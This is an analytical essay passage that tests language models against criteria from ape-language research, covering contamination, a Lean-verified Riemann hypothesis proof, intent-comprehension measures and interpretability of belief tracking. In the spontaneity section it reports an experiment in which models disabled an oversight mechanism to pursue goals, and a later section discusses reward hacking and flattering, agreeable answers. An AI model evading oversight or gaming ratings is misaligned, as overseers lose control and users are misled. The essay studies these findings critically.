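The dispute over signing apes produced five tests of a learner's words: spontaneity, novelty, turn-taking, declarative use and comprehension. These tests are meant to show whether the learner's words are its own and whether it uses them for more than getting a reward. That is a more basic question than how well a model works with a partner, which the reference games measure.

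In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare ape research with studies of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want from a system. They think these studies repeat the mistakes of the ape projects by crediting the system with human traits, relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and not spelling out what a more mundane explanation would predict. These cautions apply to any claim about what models understand. The five tests are harder to transfer, because psychologists designed them for animals that knew no human language except what their trainers showed them, while a language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

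### Spontaneity and turn-taking

Terrace and colleagues called a sign spontaneous if it had not occurred in the teacher's previous utterance. Savage-Rumbaugh's team was stricter and excluded anything that a question or a displayed object had elicited. A chat model always fails the stricter definition, since it outputs nothing until a user writes to it. It nearly always passes Terrace's, since a user who asks why the sky is blue gets back dozens of words she did not use. Neither result is evidence about understanding, because both follow from how the software works.

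A fairer version of the test needs a system that can send a message when nobody has just asked it for one. An agent that works for hours on a single instruction can do this. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude did not solve it but found another new result. Anthropic reports that Claude volunteered to write a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. This looks like informing, but it is a single anecdote from the model's own developer, and a model trained on people's preferences may offer a write-up after any long piece of work.

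Researchers also have to look for hidden prompts. Nim signed his own name by drawing two fingers down his temple. A teacher could prompt the sign by holding out two fingers, and Terrace's team did not count a sign prompted this way as spontaneous. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs, then let them find out that their developers wanted something else. Some of the models disabled an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do uninstructed. An instruction to pursue a goal at all costs is rather like the teacher's two fingers, so the experiment is better evidence of a capability than of a propensity.

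The infant study with the misplaced hole-puncher suggests a controlled test for agents. Suppose an agent sorting a company's files finds an addition error in a colleague's spreadsheet. The error doesn't affect the agent's own task. In half of the runs, the colleague has left a note saying that she knows about it. An agent that tells her only when she doesn't know is adjusting to what she needs. One that tells her every time may just be reporting whatever it finds. The instructions could not ask the agent to report problems, and researchers would need many runs, since a model can behave differently each time.

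The turn-taking standard applies even less well to language models. Nim constantly interrupted his teachers, but a chat model can't interrupt, because the software runs it only after the user has sent a message. Its orderly turns are therefore not evidence that it has learned to take turns in conversation. A group chat would be a better test, because the model might have to work out whether a remark was meant for it and whether it had anything to add.

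### Answers in the training text

Terrace did not notice the cues that Nim's teachers gave with their hands until he studied the videotapes. A model's training text can supply answers in a similar way, but the text may be years old, and researchers have no recording to review. When a researcher gives a model a well-known psychological test, thousands of articles may already describe the test and its correct answer.

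Hu and colleagues describe a further problem that they call "training away". Researchers publish an example that a model gets wrong, the developers update the model, and it now gets that example right. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time it fails, somebody adds the missing answer, so its scores improve although it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after a test is published.

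Terrace's team concluded that any new study of apes would need a permanent visual record of what the animal signed and in what context. The equivalent for a model would be a searchable copy of its training text. Researchers could then look for earlier versions of an answer, just as researchers searched the conversations of Panbanisha and Panpanzee for earlier versions of a combination. A summary like those OpenAI publishes is not enough. Even a search of the full text would find only close matches, and a model might also have put an answer together from several texts.

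New combinations of words from apes impressed people because they were rare. "Water bird" became famous although it was only two signs long. But almost any long paragraph a language model writes is new, in the sense that nobody has written exactly those words before. A model's output is evidence against copying only if it contains something correct that was not in the training text and that nobody could get right just by sounding plausible.

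### A proof that nobody had to copy

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

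The next day, mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

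A model cannot have copied this proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from its training text, because no proof existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters had not expected one until around 2035. He also mentions the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, but Masullo says it has problems and is far from ready.

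Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's teachers to the trainer of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof. The trainer breathed out when Hans reached the right number, and the horse stopped. He could give this cue, without meaning to, because he knew the answer. Alpöge did not know the answer, so he cannot have cued Claude in this way. He did contribute a great deal. By his own account, he had the idea of combining two approaches and guided the work to a setting where they might fit together. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so he cannot have been supplying the later steps.

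Another lean explanation is that the model tried things until the checker accepted them, much as Nim, on Terrace's interpretation, kept signing until he got his orange. Claude may well have found many small steps by trial and error, as mathematicians also do. Blind trial and error would not have produced the whole proof, because there are far too many possible sequences of steps. The proof also uses published results, which Rubinstein has begun to list, but so would a proof by a person. Somebody or something still had to work out how to derive the hypothesis from those results, and that was not in any text.

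The proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models only reproduce what people have written. It is also strong evidence that they understand, at least in mathematics, in the sense of using terms correctly in inference. One could still say that a model has no grasp of what "prime" refers to, but this is harder to defend for numbers than for dogs, since people don't learn about large primes by seeing them either.

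We can learn little about shared intentionality from the proof, because a Lean checker has no point of view to take into account. It accepts any step that follows, whatever it was shown before and whoever wrote it. A mathematician explaining a proof to a colleague has to judge what the colleague already knows and which steps will be surprising or boring to read. The Lean community certified the proof within a day and wrote that it looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It is a working draft and does not yet prove outright thirteen of the hypotheses it relies on.

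In the same year, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid had trouble with an ordinary paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, that presented a new result about the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes him as calling it "so poorly written". This is weak evidence that models cannot take account of a reader, since plenty of mathematicians write badly and nobody doubts that they can share attention. But it does illustrate that finding a result and explaining it are separate achievements. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the one meant to be readable has about 300,000, though the additional lines are not needed to check the proof.

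One could directly test a model's ability to explain. The model would explain the same lemma to a student and to a specialist, who would each then try to use it on a new problem. If the model had fitted each explanation to its reader, swapping the explanations should make both readers do worse.

### Declaratives and rewards

Researchers paid close attention whenever an ape seemed to comment on something, because such comments were rare and suggested an unusual motive. Language models produce declarative sentences in enormous numbers because they learn to continue human text, much of which consists of statements. They would do this whether or not they had any wish to inform anyone. Mahowald and colleagues recall that people attributed intelligence and intentions even to Eliza, a much simpler chatbot from the 1960s. A declarative from a model is therefore not evidence of the motive that makes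 declaratives interesting in infants.

Rewards also complicate the comparison. An ape usually got food, tickling or praise during the exchange and could expect it. A model is rewarded during training but normally receives nothing for its answers when someone later uses it, so in that respect its statements are less tied to reward than Kanzi's. But training may have left it with habits that earned rewards without serving the user, as if an ape kept signing for food long after the food had stopped.

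Summerfield and colleagues liken Nim's strategy of signing until he got a treat to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Human ratings make some kinds of reward hacking easy. If raters like confident and agreeable answers, a model can earn good ratings by giving them. Its statements would then work like an ape's requests, even though they would still look like attempts to inform.

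A history of reward does not settle the question by itself, since infants have one too. The answer depends on what the speaker responds to now. Infants who had received the toy they asked for still often corrected an adult who seemed to have misunderstood them. A similar test for a model would involve a user who is satisfied but mistaken. Suppose a model tells a traveller that her train leaves from platform 4, and she answers, "Perfect, thanks, I'll head to platform 9." A model responding only to her satisfaction would wish her a good journey. If it corrects her, it is responding to whether she has understood.

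This test is also imperfect, because developers reward accuracy too and would want a model to correct obvious slips. It would be more convincing if the model also corrected misunderstandings that only someone following the conversation closely would notice, and left alone slips that did not matter to the user. Even then, it would show that the model keeps track of what the user has understood, but not that it cares.

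### Comprehension apart from production

A test of comprehension can be too easy. When Washoe was shown a red ball and asked what colour it was, the Gardners accepted "blue" as correct because blue is a colour. Terrace and colleagues objected that, after much drilling, she had only learned which kind of sign went with which kind of question. A language model can fail in the same way when it gives a wrong answer in the right form and tone.

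One remedy is to use invented words, since no earlier text can contain the answers. A researcher might tell a model that to "florp" a door is to close it so that it looks locked when it isn't, then ask what happens when a landlord florps the cellar door and a burglar comes by. The burglar could walk straight in, but he probably won't try the handle because he will think the door is locked. The definition consists of ordinary words, however, so the test measures whether a model can use a new word in inference, not whether the word refers to anything for the model. The format will also be familiar to the model, since text contains many tests with made-up words.

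Another remedy is to alter a familiar situation. In one well-known kind of story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a good reader will say that Sam believes it contains chocolate. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks in a set of such stories, about as many as six-year-olds do. Other researchers then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. Several models that had got the original right, including GPT-3.5, still answered chocolate.

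The models had apparently learned something about stories with misleading labels that did not depend on what Sam can see. But these were early models, and Hu and colleagues give reasons for caution about such failures that still apply. People also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A reader might fail by overlooking what "transparent" implies, which is a failure of physical reasoning. Text can also mislead in a way that a real scene does not. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell what is in the bag, a reader will wonder why the writer included that detail.

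These stories concern what a character believes. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test of whether a model grasps what its own user wants. If it does, its answers should stay the same when the user rewords her request and change when she wants something different. They divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

IS + AS + MU = 1

Intent sensitivity is the share of variation in a model's output due to differences in what the user wants. Articulation sensitivity is the share due to differences in how the user words the same request. Model uncertainty is the variation left when the model gets exactly the same request again. To get natural rewordings, Kunievsky and Evans translated each request through a series of very different languages and back into English. They tested five models from the Llama and Gemma families on requests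 about topics such as health, finance and travel. Larger models typically had higher intent sensitivity than smaller ones in the same family, but the gains were uneven and often modest, and larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

The method protects against one error the Gardners made, since a model cannot do well by giving the same type of answer to every question of a certain type. But it measures consistency, not correctness, so a model that misunderstood each request in the same way, however the user phrased it, would score well. Kunievsky and Evans also define intent by the answers the user wants. They therefore treat a question about a coin toss and a question about whether a random number is positive as having the same intent, because both should produce the answers 1 and 0 equally often, although most people would say these are different questions.

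### Looking inside a model

The ape researchers could only infer what an animal was thinking from what it did. With a language model, researchers can record every internal state and replace one with another to see what changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) did this with three openly available models, two Llama and one Qwen.

They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other is doing. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer coffee, but if asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it should answer that this is unknown. Prakash and colleagues tested how the model arrives at such answers by running it on two stories and copying part of its internal state from one run into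 the other. The steps for one pair of stories were roughly these:

1. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", which is the second drink the story mentions.
2. In the other story, the right answer is "tea", which is the first drink that story mentions.
3. The researchers took the model's state at the end of the other story and put it into the run on the original story, at one layer of the network at a time.
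4. When they did this at a late layer, the model answered "tea". It had already found the word, and they had copied it across.
5. When they did this at a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

The informative answer is "beer", the first drink in the original story. So the state at the middle layers contained something like the instruction "the first drink" rather than a word, and the model then retrieved that drink from the text. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. A simple association between Carla's name and drinks that often occur near it would not explain the answer "beer".

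When a story added that Bob could observe Carla's actions, the model formed an additional internal marker for who could see whom. When asked about Bob, it used this marker to retrieve what Carla had done. This is the most relevant finding for joint attention and common ground, because both depend on keeping track of who has seen what.

The experiment has clear limits. The stories follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, though they found the same mechanism in another set of stories. On a lean interpretation, the model keeps a good record of which name goes with which drink and has no notion of belief. But anyone who answers such questions has to keep a record of this kind, and it is hard to say what else a reader of this story would need. A more serious limitation is that the model only reads about Bob and Carla, as a person might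 read about characters in a novel, and neither of them is talking to it. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether a model keeps similar records about its own user, or about what the user thinks the model has seen.

### "It's doing it again"

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that runs on a vision-language model that her kettle keeps switching off before the water boils, and they work out that the lid needs pressing down. The next day, she points her phone's camera at the kettle and says, "It's doing it again." The assistant answers, "Switching off early? The lid looks slightly raised, so try pressing it down like yesterday."

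This is a good reply, because she doesn't mention the kettle, the fault, or what she wants. By itself it is weak evidence, because kettles have few common faults and the assistant could have guessed. Researchers would need to vary the scene, check whether the reply changes with it, and look for the internal states responsible. The five criteria taken from Tomasello's account require different variations.

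To test for joint attention, researchers could change what the user believes the assistant can see. Suppose the video has frozen on an old view of the sink, but she hasn't noticed and thinks they are both looking at the kettle. A partner who was keeping track of this would tell her that the picture had frozen, but wouldn't need to if she had switched the camera off herself. Inside the system, researchers would look for one state that represents what the camera shows and another that represents what she thinks the assistant sees. Changing only the second should change the reply. This would extend the method of Prakash and colleagues from characters in a story to a partner. It would leave open whether a system that receives camera frames is attending to anything. No result about internal states will persuade someone who thinks that attending requires conscious experience.

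The word "again" makes common ground the easiest criterion to test. The woman might share the assistant with a housemate who had complained the day before that the kettle was leaking. If the assistant has heard about the leak only from the housemate, it should not assume that the woman means the leak, though it might ask. An assistant that stored every conversation in one file and searched it for "kettle" would make this mistake. To pass for the right reason, the system would need a record of who took part in which conversation, and that record would have to influence the reply. The record could be a note in a file or a state inside the network. There is no agreement on how many levels of mutual knowledge common ground requires, so even a complete description of the system would not settle whether it had common ground in the full sense, though this problem is just as serious for infants.

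The assistant has to recognise her communicative intentions and, on Tomasello's account, have such intentions itself. Researchers can test recognition by changing what she is trying to do. If she is speaking to her son across the kitchen while the phone happens to be on, the assistant should keep quiet. Kunievsky and Evans's method also applies here. "There it goes again" and "same as yesterday" should get much the same reply, but if she is filming the kettle because its whistle sounds like a tune, "it's doing it again" should get a different one. Researchers could then check whether the system has a state that represents what she wants and stays the same across the rewordings.

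It is harder to find an intention of the assistant's own. If the user presses down the kettle's handle instead of its lid, the assistant should notice and rephrase its advice. A state that represented what the user was supposed to understand, and led the assistant to correct her when she misunderstood, would have the same role as such an intention has in a person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that models cannot have the intentions that meaning requires, could still deny that this state was an intention. Further observation of the conversation would not settle whether having that role is enough.

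Her remark could have any of the three cooperative motives. She may be requesting help, informing the assistant that yesterday's remedy has failed, or sharing her exasperation with a kettle she has given up on. The assistant should be able to tell these apart from her tone and the situation, though people also make the mistake of offering a repair to someone who only wants to laugh about the problem. To test the assistant's own motives, researchers could put in the picture a frayed cord that she has not asked about but needs to know about. If the assistant mentions the cord to her but not to an electrician who has just said he is about to replace it, it is informing selectively. Researchers could also check whether a state representing the danger to her leads to the warning, or whether any frayed cord triggers it. Neither result would establish that the assistant wanted to help. If cooperative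 motives are mainly an acquisition condition, this matters less for understanding than it may seem.

Testing for role reversal requires a new word. Suppose the woman says the kettle is "sulking" when it switches off early. The next morning the assistant might ask her, "Is it sulking again?" It would be using her word towards her and relying on her to understand it. With the housemate, who doesn't know this use of the word, it should say "switching off early" instead. The internal states that the word produces when she says it should also overlap with those that lead the assistant to use it. If they did, the assistant would have the two-sided grasp of the word that role reversal gives a child, but it might not have acquired it that way. Training text contains both sides of many conversations, so a model may have learned to use words in both directions without having taken anyone's place. Researchers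 would have to study the assistant's training to find out, because observing the finished assistant cannot reveal how it learned this.
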